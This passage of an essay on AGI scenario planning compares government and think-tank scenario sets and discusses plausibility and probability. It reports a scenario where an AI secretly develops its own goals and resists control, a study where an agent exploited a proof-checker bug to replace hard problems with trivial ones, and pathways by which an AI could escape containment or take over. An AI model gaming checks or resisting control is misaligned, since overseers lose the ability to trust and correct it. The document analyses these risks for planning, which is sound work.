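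The team gave each uncertainty two extreme outcomes, which produced 32 combinations. It acknowledged that the extremes were "unrealistically binary" and planned to restore the detail when writing the stories. The team then tested each outcome against every other and eliminated 19 combinations as implausible or incoherent. Experts voted on the remaining 13, and the team kept five that seemed diverse and interesting enough, so a coherent future could be dropped for being dull or too similar to another.

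The team also excluded largely benign futures. Officials were going to test policies against the scenarios, so the scenarios could not include new British policy, and most of the experts consulted thought a good outcome would require some. A reader who assumed the set covered the full range of possible futures would therefore be too pessimistic.

The update in Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, keeps the approach but treats labour displacement as a sixth uncertainty, so as not to confuse how widely people use AI with what it does to jobs. Two extremes for each of six factors would give 64 combinations, although the update does not report a new count. It scores its five scenarios from 1 to 5:

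| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are relative to what the Office considers plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for capability describes systems substantially better than those of mid-2026. "Security" covers both misuse and whether AI does what its operators intend.

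Only one scenario, Take-Off, has the highest capability score, and it also has the lowest score for security. In it, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the leading system has secretly developed goals of its own and resists control. The 2023 set had two scenarios with top capability, one scoring 1 for safety and the other 4. The update merged them into one scenario with a score of 1. The Office explains that both older scenarios involved misaligned AI and that the new score reflects this better.

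That may be a fair correction, but it leaves no scenario in which AI far surpasses people and still obeys its operators. The Office observes that security measures typically lag behind capability, which is a reason to expect the two scores to move in opposite directions, but not to rule out the alternative. A finance ministry, for example, might want to know how to tax a few firms whose obedient AI does most of the country's work. If the tax fails in Take-Off, the ministry can't tell whether the firms or the AI caused the failure. Transformation Economy has controllable AI and powerful firms, but its AI only matches an average person at most tasks.

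The update added a fairly benign future, Augmented Growth, in which dangerous incidents push governments and developers to do better safety work, and humans stay involved in most tasks. Transformation Economy has the same level of capability but far more unemployment, a combination that would have been harder to express with the old set of five uncertainties. When the health department adapted the five scenarios, it assumed high capability and so used only three: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. These happen to run roughly from good to bad.

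### Nine yes-or-no questions and 512 combinations

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, began its set in August 2024 with 25 parameters that could affect major decisions about AI. It narrowed them to nine, trying to pick ones that did not cause one another. Most have an exact threshold. "Automated AI R&D", for example, requires AI agents that can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold. A "multilateral AI safety agreement" must bind at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China.

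The other seven concern economically useful agents, guardrails against misuse, alignment methods that work on AI too advanced for humans to check, a narrow American lead over China, a clear front-runner among developers, powerful models that anyone can download, and an escalating rivalry between the United States and China. Job loss is not among the nine because the Centre considered it mostly a consequence of how autonomous AI systems are. The British team later treated it as a separate factor. That seems better for anyone interested in wages, since AI is equally capable in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy but affects workers very differently.

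Nine yes-or-no parameters give 512 combinations. The Centre describes four rules for striking some of them out:

| Combination excluded | Reason given |
|---|---|
| No automated AI research, and no reliable method for aligning very advanced AI | Alignment matters less if AI does not become so capable |
| A clear front-runner and a narrow US lead, without a multilateral agreement | The first two cannot both be true |
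| Powerful downloadable models without large-scale misuse | Futures with misuse are more relevant to policy |
| An escalating US–China rivalry without automated AI research | Governments would not race without the prospect of runaway progress |

Unlike the others, the rule about downloadable models has nothing to do with coherence. The Centre says it dropped this future "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse deserves more attention and the set had to stay manageable. This is a legitimate way to choose, but readers need to remember it. If powerful open models lead to large-scale misuse in every scenario that has them, a government could easily conclude that openness always ends badly, when the Centre left the other cases out. A government deciding whether to restrict open models particularly needs the excluded future, because a ban would do the most harm there for the least benefit.

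The Centre also seems to have coded this rule backwards. The parameter values printed beside the rule remove powerful open models with failed guardrails, which are the misuse cases the Centre wanted to keep. The finished scenarios follow the rule's wording rather than its code. In one, a research collective breaks the guardrails on a powerful open model, and hackers use the altered versions for a wave of ransomware attacks.

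The rule about the American lead contains another slip. In the Centre's table of parameters, a "narrow" lead means that the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one, but the explanation of the rule describes it as an American lead of at least a year. Under the second definition, an American company a year ahead of everyone would satisfy both outcomes, so there would be no reason to exclude the combination.

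The rule makes much more sense under the table's definition, since an American front-runner with a year's lead over all its competitors cannot also be less than a year ahead of China. But if the front-runner were Chinese, the best American developer would be behind, and so would count as less than a year ahead of China. Taken literally, the rule therefore excludes every future in which a Chinese developer leads the world by a year and no international agreement exists, even though such a future is coherent and many governments would want to think about it.

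The alignment rule has a similar side effect. It removes worlds where AI research stays in human hands and nobody has solved alignment, and keeps those where somebody has. The Centre probably meant that solving alignment hardly matters in a slow world, so one version was enough, but it removed the more natural version.

Together, the four rules leave 210 of the 512 combinations, and correcting the code for downloadable models would not change that number. The Centre then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten clusters by discussing which futures were "must-haves" and which differences changed the story. Most of the selection among coherent futures was therefore a matter of judgement, as the Centre acknowledges in calling its approach pragmatic. The published rules are still valuable because they let an outsider find the missing Chinese front-runner, which would be impossible if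 the Centre had just written down the futures that came to mind.

Twenty outside experts, none invited from industry, reviewed the drafts, and their comments changed the stories. For instance, the team had assumed that an arms race between the United States and China would lead to open conflict. Some reviewers thought a long stand-off was more likely, so the team wrote both endings.

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios with alternative endings: The Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. The alternative endings let it cover more futures without readers having to learn a new world each time. In The Plateau, a fictional company called FrontierAI bets on a huge training run in 2027. If the run disappoints, investors flee, but people get time to adapt and AI becomes cheap, useful and widely available. If it succeeds, rivals copy the breakthrough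 and ransomware attacks follow. The technical failure leads to the happier ending, a possibility that a set of scenarios would miss if it equated technical progress with a good outcome.

### Sorting by value and sorting by cause

Özcan and colleagues chart their five scenarios on two axes, the speed of AI progress and how concentrated its development is. Neither axis runs from good to bad. Optimistic, pragmatic and catastrophic scenarios are instead sorted by how much their authors like the result.

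In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (2023), the economist Anton Korinek sorts three scenarios by a cause, the speed of AI progress. He uses AGI to mean AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, which is stricter than most economic definitions. In the "business as usual" scenario, AI automates some mental work and the displaced workers move, on average, into more productive jobs. In the "baseline" scenario, AI reaches AGI gradually over 20 years. In the "aggressive" scenario, it reaches AGI within five years. Korinek considered each scenario more than 10 percent likely.

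The scenarios are based on a disagreement about whether there is a limit to the complexity of tasks the human brain can handle. Since the Industrial Revolution, people whose work was automated have moved on to more complex tasks. If there is no limit, this can continue, and the result is business as usual. If there is a limit, machines will eventually reach it, but it is uncertain when.

Korinek ran the three scenarios through an economic model developed with Donghyun Suh. Output grows much faster in the two AGI scenarios than under business as usual. Wages rise at first in all three, but collapse in the AGI scenarios as the economy approaches AGI. Both the faster growth and the wage collapse occur because plentiful machines replace scarce workers. Korinek concludes that it should be possible to compensate workers out of the gains. The model assumes an efficient, competitive economy, and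 Korinek notes that regulation, shortages of chips or a preference for human judges and priests could slow the change.

Neither AGI scenario is therefore good or bad in itself. AGI in five years could leave most people better off if the tax and welfare system is generous, and AGI in 20 years could impoverish them if it isn't. This makes the set useful for testing policy, because it separates what happens to a government from what the government does about it. Sets sorted by value tend to mix the two. The Millennium Project's "If Humans Were Free" turns out well partly because governments have introduced a guaranteed income. A ministry can't use the story to test whether that policy works, because the policy's success is part of the story.

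Sorting by cause also makes it easier to see which scenario is coming true. Korinek suggests watching AI's performance on technical tests, investment in its development and the number of firms adopting it, and later productivity and employment statistics. Rapid progress on the tests would point towards the aggressive scenario years before anyone knew whether the outcome was good.

The drawback is that the set doesn't help anyone decide what to aim for. Korinek's three scenarios also differ only in the arrival of AGI and barely address whether people can control it. Anyone who takes AGI as given can discard business as usual, which leaves two scenarios. A planner worried about loss of control would have to add a second factor, as the British set does. It first divides scenarios by whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off, then varies other factors within each group.

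McKinsey's article recommends building a set from at least two variables that do not depend on each other, and warns against arranging scenarios along a single line from "very good" to "very bad". This is good advice for AGI, because on a single line everything tends to go right or wrong together, as control and institutions did in the trio of Steady plenty, Orderly inequality and Breakdown.

### Why three is popular, and what goes wrong

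A set usually has a best, a middle and a worst case, according to *Scenario forecasting*, a chapter of an online textbook from OTexts. Three futures are few enough for a minister to remember through a meeting. A small set also takes less work, because each scenario needs a story and expert review, and officials then have to test every policy against it. Testing ten policies takes 30 discussions with three scenarios and 80 with eight.

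The standard objection to using three scenarios is that readers take the middle one as the forecast. "Show three and people always pick the middle one," according to the McKinsey article. PBL, the Dutch government's environmental assessment agency, similarly advises that an odd number of scenarios may lead users to assume the middle one is the most probable.

It would be a serious mistake to treat the middle scenario as the most likely, because its position depends on the extremes the authors chose. If a team makes its catastrophic scenario worse, a grimmer future can seem moderate, as the Millennium Project's "mixed bag" does, without being any more likely. Labels can also make a scenario seem more likely. Korinek calls AGI in 20 years the "baseline", which many readers will take to mean "expected", even though the article gives it no higher probability than the others.

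McKinsey's claim that people are always drawn to the middle of three scenarios comes from a consultant's experience, not an experiment. Psychologists have found that shoppers often like a product more when it is the middle option of three. Choosing a product is different from judging which future is likely, so this finding makes the warning more credible but doesn't prove it. The press coverage of the Dallas Fed's chart also fits the warning, although the economists who drew the chart had preferred the modest line too.

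The same McKinsey article suggests another explanation. Managers who see a range of scenarios tend to prefer the ones closest to their present situation and dismiss the extremes as things that won't happen. If so, the middle scenario attracts people only because it usually resembles the present. Researchers could test the two explanations by showing one group scenarios A, B and C and another group B, C and D, and asking both how likely B and C are. If the middle position itself attracts people, B should seem likelier to the first group and C to the second. The result would help in deciding how many scenarios to use, because an even number removes the middle one but wouldn't stop people from preferring whichever is closest to the present.

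### Two, four or more

A set of two scenarios has no middle case. Sunter's high road and low road were such a set, and South Africans could grasp the choice at once. But according to the McKinsey article, two scenarios are too few unless a single factor dominates. With AGI, several factors matter. A set of two also easily turns into a promise and a threat.

The best-known set of four comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. *Narrative Storylines and Scenario Quantifications*, from the IPCC, explains that the number of storylines was even to avoid suggesting a "central" or "most likely" case, more than two to show that the future depends on many things, and no more than four to keep the work from becoming too complicated. Six modelling teams later turned the four storylines into 40 numerical scenarios. The lead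 author of the IPCC's set, Davis, also headed the scenarios team at Shell (Davis 2002), so the choice had some practical experience behind it. Shell had tried four, three and two scenarios and found that four encouraged more divergent thinking, according to a book quoted by the blog Business901.

The IPCC also chose not to rank its storylines, which it named A1, A2, B1 and B2 in no particular order. *Emissions Scenarios* treats all four as equally possible and says that each has features people could see as positive or negative.

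Writers about AGI can copy only part of the IPCC's approach. The IPCC left out disasters, partly because a collapsing world economy might emit little greenhouse gas and would create problems more urgent than climate change. But disasters are the main reason many people want a set of AGI scenarios. Neutral names such as "A2" are also harder to remember than names such as "Take-Off". The McKinsey article recommends catchy names of two to four words, because people forget scenarios that lack them.

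A set with a larger odd number of scenarios still has a middle one, which readers may take as the forecast. The British set has five, and the third is Augmented Growth. A reader who took it as the forecast would be planning for the scenario with the best security and the most international cooperation of the five.

Another advantage of four scenarios is that they can show every pair of factors in all four possible combinations, as Steady plenty, Unchecked owners, Quiet drift and Containment do in the example. The minister who trusts good regulators can now compare a world where control fails and institutions keep pace with one where both fail. Two yes-or-no factors combine in four ways, so a set of three always misses at least one combination. A team that wants a complete disaster in its set can use the other four of the eight futures, which have the same property.

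Some sets are much larger. Researchers at RAND have described eight futures in which AGI changes the balance of power between countries, and the physicist Max Tegmark lists twelve outcomes of advanced AI in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). Tegmark's "benevolent dictator" is an AI that rules people kindly, while his "enslaved god" is a superintelligence that people confine and use for good or ill. In a set of three, both would probably be lumped into a vague middle scenario. Twelve futures are too many for most ministries to test a budget against, but a long list is useful for finding what a short one has missed.

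A team that only has time for three scenarios can still avoid an obvious middle. It could choose Lawless plenty, Orderly inequality and Guided comfort. Only the institutions have failed in the first, only the sharing of benefits in the second, and only the control of AI in the third. People will disagree about which is worst, and each calls for a different policy.

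## Plausibility: could it happen?

A scenario is plausible if it could happen in a way that fits what people know about the world, even if it is unlikely. The British team removed some implausible futures by striking out contradictory combinations. Other futures contain no contradictions but are still implausible, because nobody in them has a reason to do what the story requires.

### Possible, plausible, probable and desirable

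A scenario might have a company build a superintelligence and immediately give it to the United Nations. This is possible, since no law of logic or physics forbids it. It is plausible only if the scenario explains why the owners would give away the most valuable product in history and why their government would let them. A forecaster might accept the explanation and still put the probability at one in a thousand. Whether the gift would be desirable is a separate question.

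Writers about the future often use "possible", "plausible" and "probable" interchangeably. Van der Helm (2006), in *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility*, argues that they would be clearer about their purpose if they distinguished between the words. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) gives a working definition of a plausible scenario as one with enough evidence for people to consider it "occurrable". The article also separates plausibility from desirability. This matters for optimistic and catastrophic scenarios because people easily accept thin evidence for a future they hope for or want to warn others about.

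*Understanding “plausibility”* (2019) reports that no definition of plausibility is generally accepted, and distinguishes two uses of the idea. One is to screen out scenarios that aren't worth anyone's time. The other is to help people anticipate unfamiliar futures by having them work out how those futures could come about. A team that uses plausibility only to reject scenarios misses this second benefit.

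### Is plausibility a weak form of probability?

People who call a scenario implausible often just mean that it is very unlikely. If that is all the word means, a writer who calls a scenario plausible is forecasting that its probability is above some minimum, without saying what that minimum is.

Others hold that plausibility is a different kind of judgement from probability. The probabilities of all the rival outcomes have to add up to 1, so a forecaster needs a complete list of them, and adding an outcome takes probability away from the rest. Plausibility has no fixed total, so Steady plenty, Quiet drift and the other six futures in the earlier example can all be plausible, and adding a ninth would not make any of them less so.

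The economist G. L. S. Shackle built a theory on this idea. In it, people rate an outcome by how much it would surprise them, and several rival outcomes can all be completely unsurprising. *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* (Derbyshire) argues that the theory supports the planners' preference for plausibility over probability. *Scenarios, probability and possible futures* (Ha-Duong, 2006) applies the mathematical theory of possibility to the distant future. That theory makes the difference between plausibility and probability exact. If Quiet drift and Breakdown each have a probability of 0.2, the probability of one or the other is 0.4. If 0.2 is instead each scenario's degree of possibility, their combined possibility is still 0.2, because the theory takes the larger value instead of the sum.

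These theories show that people could judge plausibility separately from probability, but not whether they do. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) tested this on 264 graduates in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*. Participants studied diagrams of the forces behind coronavirus deaths and British house prices, saw the current figures, and gave a high and a low value for a date some months ahead. Some were asked for "surprising" values, some for "plausible" values and some for "probable" ones.

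For house prices, starting from about £264,000, the average gap between the high and low values was roughly £190,000 for "surprising", £90,000 for "plausible" and £75,000 for "probable". The small difference between "plausible" and "probable" was significant only on a one-sided test, and for coronavirus deaths the researchers found no significant difference between the two.

Asking people for plausible extremes therefore seems to stretch their thinking barely further than asking for probable ones. The experiment suggests that people who judge plausibility intuitively will end up making a rough guess at probability. It doesn't prove that the two ideas are the same, because participants picked numbers on a familiar scale and didn't have to judge whether a story about a new technology was coherent.

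*Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (Ramírez and Selin, 2014) recommends exploring ways to combine plausibility and probability instead of choosing between them. For AGI, a sensible combination is to put scenarios through explicit plausibility tests first, then estimate a probability only for those that pass and are precise enough to have one.

### Four tests

A plausible scenario must be internally consistent. Each step needs a cause in the present or in an earlier step. The people and organisations should act in line with their interests, unless the story explains why they don't. Nothing in it may exceed known physical or economic limits.

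The management scholar Paul Schoemaker divided consistency into three checks. Planners first ask whether the trends in a scenario fit together within its time frame. A scenario in which a country trebles its electricity supply in two years to run data centres would fail this check. They then ask whether the outcomes can go together, which would rule out full employment in a world where AGI does every job for a tenth of the wage. Finally, they ask whether the scenario leaves powerful actors in positions that they dislike and could change, as it would if a nuclear power did nothing while a rival built a system able to disarm it.

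Writers seem to find coherence easier to achieve than plausibility. A scenario may be internally consistent even if no credible series of events leads to it. In *Scenario generation and scenario quality using the cone of plausibility*, researchers trained people in a forecasting technique and asked what might happen in the six months after Turkey banned Syrian refugees from entering. On average, participants produced three scenarios: a baseline, a best case and a worst case. The scenarios were more likely to be high quality in coherence than in any other criterion, including plausibility.

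### An optimistic step: AI defeats most diseases

Amodei hopes AI will cure most diseases and double the human lifespan within ten years. The steps are easy to describe. AI would propose treatments, laboratories would test them, doctors would run trials, regulators would approve the ones that work, and factories would make them. Patients, drug companies and health ministries have good reasons to want this.

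The timing is a bigger problem, partly because nobody will have reached the age of 160 within ten years of AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at the AI company Google DeepMind, also lists limits that would apply even to a superintelligence. One is that experiments on things too complex to simulate accurately, such as living organisms, run in real time. A trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, unless regulators accept an earlier sign of success.

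Genewein and colleagues caution that limits like these do not easily show whether superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as "cure" ageing. Here they are a reason to change the step's date and wording. The step becomes plausible if it is rewritten so that, ten years after AGI, doctors have effective treatments for many more cancers and early trials suggest that some drugs slow ageing. A health ministry could plan for this less exciting version.

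### A pragmatic step: governments support the worst off

Barbosa and colleagues expected that by 2050 universal basic income would fall short of its full potential, and that governments would instead pay income transfers to the most vulnerable people. Thirteen researchers built this scenario from published studies and checked it for consistency. It passes the tests easily as a projection of continued automation, because many countries already make such payments and finance ministries usually prefer a limited scheme to a universal one.

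If AGI made wages collapse, as they do in Korinek's model, income support would cost each paying household far more. Suppose that a tenth of households receive £10,000 a year and the others share the cost equally. Each paying household contributes about £1,100. If six households in ten needed the money, each of the other four would have to pay £15,000. The people without wages would also be a majority of voters, with strong reason to demand more.

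Scenario writers could repair this step by including a tax on the owners of AGI, or by explaining why firms adopt it slowly enough for wages to hold up. Without such a repair, a reasonable expectation about 2050 becomes implausible once AGI is added. Nordmann, in *(Im)Plausibility2*, calls judgements of this kind "plausibility squared" because they concern what is plausible inside a world that is itself only a more or less plausible successor to ours. Much of the evidence people use to make them comes from the world without AGI.

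### A catastrophic step: one AI gains decisive power

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, by Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, includes a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of events that would cause it. Engineers use such diagrams for nuclear power stations. Behind the five steps from seed AI to catastrophe are six conditions, all of which have to hold:

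| Condition | What someone who rejects it might argue |
|---|---|
| Self-improving AI can become superintelligent | Improvement runs out before AI far exceeds people. |
| Someone builds a seed AI | Review boards or funders stop the dangerous projects. |
| Containment fails | People limit the AI's growth or confine it, or other AIs hold it in check. |
| People fail to make its goals safe | Developers build in safe goals, or teach them as the AI grows. |
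| The AI does not make its own goals safe | Sufficiently intelligent minds become cooperative. |
| Nothing deters the AI | The AI still has something to lose by attacking. |

Barrett and Baum took this structure from the existing literature and gave no probabilities. The tree lists the conditions the scenario requires but doesn't establish whether they are true. Its account of containment is also inconsistent. At one point, containment fails if people cannot limit the AI's growth or cannot contain the resulting superintelligence, but in the next sentence it fails only if both happen. Only the second version makes sense, because a superintelligence that people have contained has no decisive advantage.

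Small failures of containment already happen. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which a group of AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. When the problems became hard, one agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, although some agents reported the cheating and organised a boycott. The study makes it plausible that capable AI will find loopholes its designers missed, but taking control of the world would require much more than that.

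Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, lists six constraints that determine how far AI could go:

| Constraint | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Whether AI can handle varied and unexpected situations without instructions |
| Self-improvement | Whether AI can design a better version of itself |
| Energy efficiency | How much computation a given amount of energy allows |
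| Physical infrastructure | How fast AI can test and build better hardware |
| Relative advantage | Whether being better at prediction gives AI power over its rivals |
| Locality | How fast an AI spread over a large area can act as one, given the speed of light |

In the "upper-bound" scenario, AI never gets past the constraint on autonomy and always needs human instruction. If AI becomes autonomous but its abilities level off, many interdependent agents form an "ecosystem". In the "multipolar" scenario, one AI could in principle gain a decisive advantage, but treaties or rivalry prevent it. A "singleton", a single AI with such an advantage, has to overcome or avoid all six constraints.

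Energy requirements don't rule this out. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and the computer switches that Takahashi considered used several thousand times as much. Physics therefore allows a device to compute as much as a human brain using little energy, though going far beyond that on conventional computers would take a great deal.

The limit on how far one AI can get ahead of its rivals is a more serious obstacle. Takahashi argues that extra computing power usually gives only a small lead, because the work needed to solve many problems grows very fast with their size. If looking one move further ahead takes ten times as much work, an AI with a thousand times its rival's computing power can look only three moves further ahead.

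Takahashi also describes a way around the obstacle. An AI that gains a temporary lead by luck might use it to acquire resources or technology before its rivals catch up, and so make the lead permanent. Anyone proposing such a scenario has to explain why rivals would not stop the AI. Governments with nuclear weapons would hate to be at the mercy of someone else's AI, so they would have to either miss the danger or have no time to respond.

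A sudden takeover by one AI is plausible only if the story explains how that AI could defeat all the others. Humans could also lose control to an ecosystem of many AIs. Companies and governments adopt autonomous agents to save money, the agents come to depend on one another, and eventually nobody can switch them off without also stopping the power supply and the banks. This could happen more easily than a sudden takeover because everyone acts as their interests suggest and no AI has to defeat the others. But it doesn't include the seizure of control in Barrett and Baum's tree, so a team that tested only their pathway would miss it.

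### Is the premise plausible?

The premise that someone achieves AGI has to be plausible too. In 2025 many computer scientists still doubted it. In *Three AI Futures*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, Peter Denning and Ted Lewis found "little evidence" that the most powerful systems of the time were anywhere close to AGI. They questioned three assumptions behind Kurzweil's prediction that machines would close in on AGI by 2029.

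One was that large language models could become generally intelligent even though they make things up. Since then, according to Genewein and colleagues, AI has produced a machine-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computing and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. It has also found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted patches for them. Models still make things up, but people can catch many of the errors when they can check the work reliably.

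Denning and Lewis also questioned whether a new technology would always be ready when the growth of an old one levelled off. So far growth has continued. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. Together these multiply the effective computing power available for AI by about 11 each year. The trend could still end, but explaining progress up to now doesn't require assuming a distant breakthrough.

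Denning and Lewis's most serious doubt was whether intelligence is computable at all, since nobody knows how to represent practical skill or common sense in a form a computer can process. A system's capabilities alone cannot settle that question, but the economic definition of AGI requires only that the system do the work, whatever common sense turns out to be.

A narrower doubt remains about whether AI trained on human ideas can form fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues treat this possible limit, the "abstraction barrier", as an open question. For example, a model trained only on texts from before Newton would probably not have arrived at general relativity. If the barrier is real, a single AI might stay near the human level at forming new ideas, but large numbers of fast copies could still far outperform human organisations.

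The "little evidence" of 2025 has become a great deal. AGI is now plausible, whether or not Brockman is right that OpenAI has already achieved it. Genewein and colleagues still report weaknesses in learning from new experience, in very long tasks and in robust planning, so a scenario that starts from AGI should explain how developers overcame them. Denning and Lewis were right not to make every danger depend on AGI. They considered it very plausible that ordinary automation could lead to "human subjugation by uncaring machines".

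Even if AGI is plausible, artificial superintelligence (ASI) needs a separate argument. *From AGI to ASI* defines AGI as matching a typical person on most cognitive tasks. It sets a much higher bar for ASI, which must at least reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and do so perhaps ten times faster. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI: more computing power and data, new kinds of AI, large groups of cooperating AIs, and AI that improves AI.

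They also list obstacles, including shortages of training data, money and energy, the difficulty of testing AI that is better than its examiners, and a deliberate slowdown. Another obstacle is that research gets harder as a field matures. Keeping chips improving at their historical pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If AI can do the research and effective computing power grows tenfold a year, the number of artificial researchers would grow 18-fold in little more than a year, at the same cost. These artificial researchers would still have to wait for the results of physical experiments.

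Genewein and colleagues conclude that continued acceleration "cannot be ruled out", which, taken literally, means only that it is possible. But they also describe routes by which superintelligence could come about, and I think that is enough to call it plausible. Most of the researchers share an employer with a commercial interest in people believing this, but readers can check the obstacles one by one.

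### Agreement about AGI, disagreement about its effects

Experts who expect AGI can still find one another's scenarios implausible. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) sorts their views into three groups. On the "dominance" view, whoever first builds superintelligence will control it and gain overwhelming power over everyone else. On the "extinction" view, people will lose control of it and probably die out. On the "replacement" view, AI will take over much or most human work, but separate states and a recognisable economy will survive.

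People who hold the first two views largely agree about how fast and how far AI will develop, but differ over whether anyone will learn to control it in time. People who hold the replacement view often, but not always, expect slower progress. Amadori and colleagues place essays by Altman and Amodei in this category, although both men expect dramatic advances within a few years. The categories are rough, and many experts don't commit to one.

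Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed in 2025 that AI is "normal technology", an idea close to the replacement view. As Genewein and colleagues summarise it, even AGI might have effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and societies would have time to adapt. A set of scenarios that assumes AGI can therefore include this future.

A "normal technology" scenario has to pass the same tests as the other scenarios. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Proponents of the scenario therefore need to explain why firms would forgo such savings for long. Laws that require a human signature, customers who insist on dealing with people, and slow reorganisation could all be part of the explanation.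 A good explanation would make this a useful pragmatic scenario that doesn't depend on AI failing to improve.

### Who decides what is plausible?

Plausibility depends on who is judging, and people tend to find familiar scenarios more plausible. Derbyshire and colleagues review a study of scenario planners who judged plausibility by "what has gone on before". This is a particular problem for AGI, because much of what matters about it would be new. Denning and Lewis knew a great deal about computing, but their assessment of the evidence was out of date by the end of the following year.

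Familiarity can also make a scenario seem more plausible than it is. Decades of films have made a machine uprising easy to imagine, and people who work on self-improving AI hear about it every day. The slow growth of an ecosystem that nobody can switch off is harder to dramatize, though it has a more credible causal path than many uprisings.

The format of a scenario exercise can affect which futures are judged plausible. *The Plausibility of Future Scenarios* (Schmidt-Scheele, 2020) explains how assessments of plausibility vary between scenario methods. *Negotiating Plausibility* (Selin, 2014) describes the challenges of negotiating what counts as plausible in NanoFutures, an American project on the social effects of nanotechnology. If participants negotiate what counts as plausible, a different group could accept different futures.

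A mixed panel helps because each member knows limits the others overlook. An AI researcher may forget how long a cancer trial takes, while a doctor may underestimate how many candidate drugs AI can propose. The panel should record its disagreements rather than just vote, because a vote would tend to remove the strangest futures. Derbyshire and colleagues' results suggest that the panel should first ask its members for surprising developments and then apply the tests.

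Judges should also state their reasons, so that later readers can check whether those reasons still hold. For example, if a scenario was judged implausible because AI could not do original mathematics, readers would know to reconsider that judgment once AI could.

Asking critics which of Barrett and Baum's six conditions they reject makes the disagreement much clearer. Someone who holds the dominance view will usually accept that AI can become superintelligent but deny that people will fail to make its goals safe. Someone who holds the replacement view is more likely to doubt that AI can become superintelligent, or that it could overpower everyone. Research on alignment might persuade the first critic but would be irrelevant to the second, who needs evidence about the limits of self-improvement and the value of a lead.

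Some critics will accept every step of a scenario and still not believe it. They may have good reason, since a long chain of likely steps can be unlikely as a whole. But they are then disputing the scenario's probability, and can still agree that it is plausible.

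## Probability: how likely is it, and should a scenario say?

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how likely a precisely described outcome is. Planners have argued for decades about whether scenarios should include one.

### Leaving the numbers out

The Government Office for Science deliberately gave no likelihoods for its British scenarios. It argues that nobody knows even the range of possible outcomes, and that more data or calculated probabilities cannot resolve the uncertainty policymakers face. Also, if one scenario were labelled 50 percent likely, a busy team might check its plans against only that one.

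Probabilities would also suit these five scenarios badly. The scenarios do not exclude one another, and the Office expects the real future to combine elements of all of them or to start as one and turn into another. If Slow Burn turned into Take-Off in 2029, both would have come true in a sense, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 1. Because the scenarios leave out new British policy, a probability for Take-Off would be the probability of Take-Off if the British government did nothing new, and few readers would remember that condition.

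The argument about deep uncertainty is weaker, because a probability expresses uncertainty without resolving it. A surgeon who gives an operation a 70 percent chance of success still doesn't know whether it will work. The Office also judges likelihood in words. It expects a few large companies to go on dominating the most advanced AI, so a reader could infer that Open Frontier, the scenario with the widest access to AI, is one of the less likely futures, but would have to guess how much less likely.

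### The climate dispute of 2001

Climate scientists had the classic argument about whether scenarios should include probabilities in *Nature*. The IPCC had published its 40 emissions scenarios in 2000 without them. In May 2001 the climatologist Stephen Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, argued that people who want to combat global warming must first assess how likely it is. But two months later Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, argued that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. Nakicenovic had worked on the IPCC's scenarios.

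The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) describes both positions. People on Schneider's side want experts to assign the probabilities, because decision-makers will otherwise assign their own without the techniques experts use to control well-known biases. Their opponents reply that how the climate and the economy work and interact is unknown or disputed, so probabilities collected from experts may give a false picture of the uncertainty.

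Schneider's side soon had an example. In July 2001 climate modellers published a probability distribution for future warming. They needed weights for the emissions scenarios, but the IPCC had provided none, so they treated 35 of the scenarios as equally likely. Probabilities had entered the debate anyway, chosen by the first people who needed them instead of by the IPCC.

Opponents of assigning probabilities have a good point about the lack of evidence. Life after AGI, like emissions in 2100, depends on laws nobody has passed and machines nobody has invented. People who read a forecast can also change the outcome. If a government reads an estimate that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent and bans the riskiest experiments, the chance falls, and nobody can tell afterwards whether the estimate was right.

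For AGI scenarios, Schneider's worry about readers seems more pressing. When scenarios come without probabilities, readers who take the middle one as the forecast are assigning their own after a few minutes' thought. An author who has spent a year on the subject can usually do better, if only by explaining how weak the evidence is.

### If AGI comes, and whether it comes

To turn the conditional probability of a scenario that assumes AGI into an ordinary one, a reader has to multiply:

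P(catastrophe) = P(AGI) × P(catastrophe given AGI)

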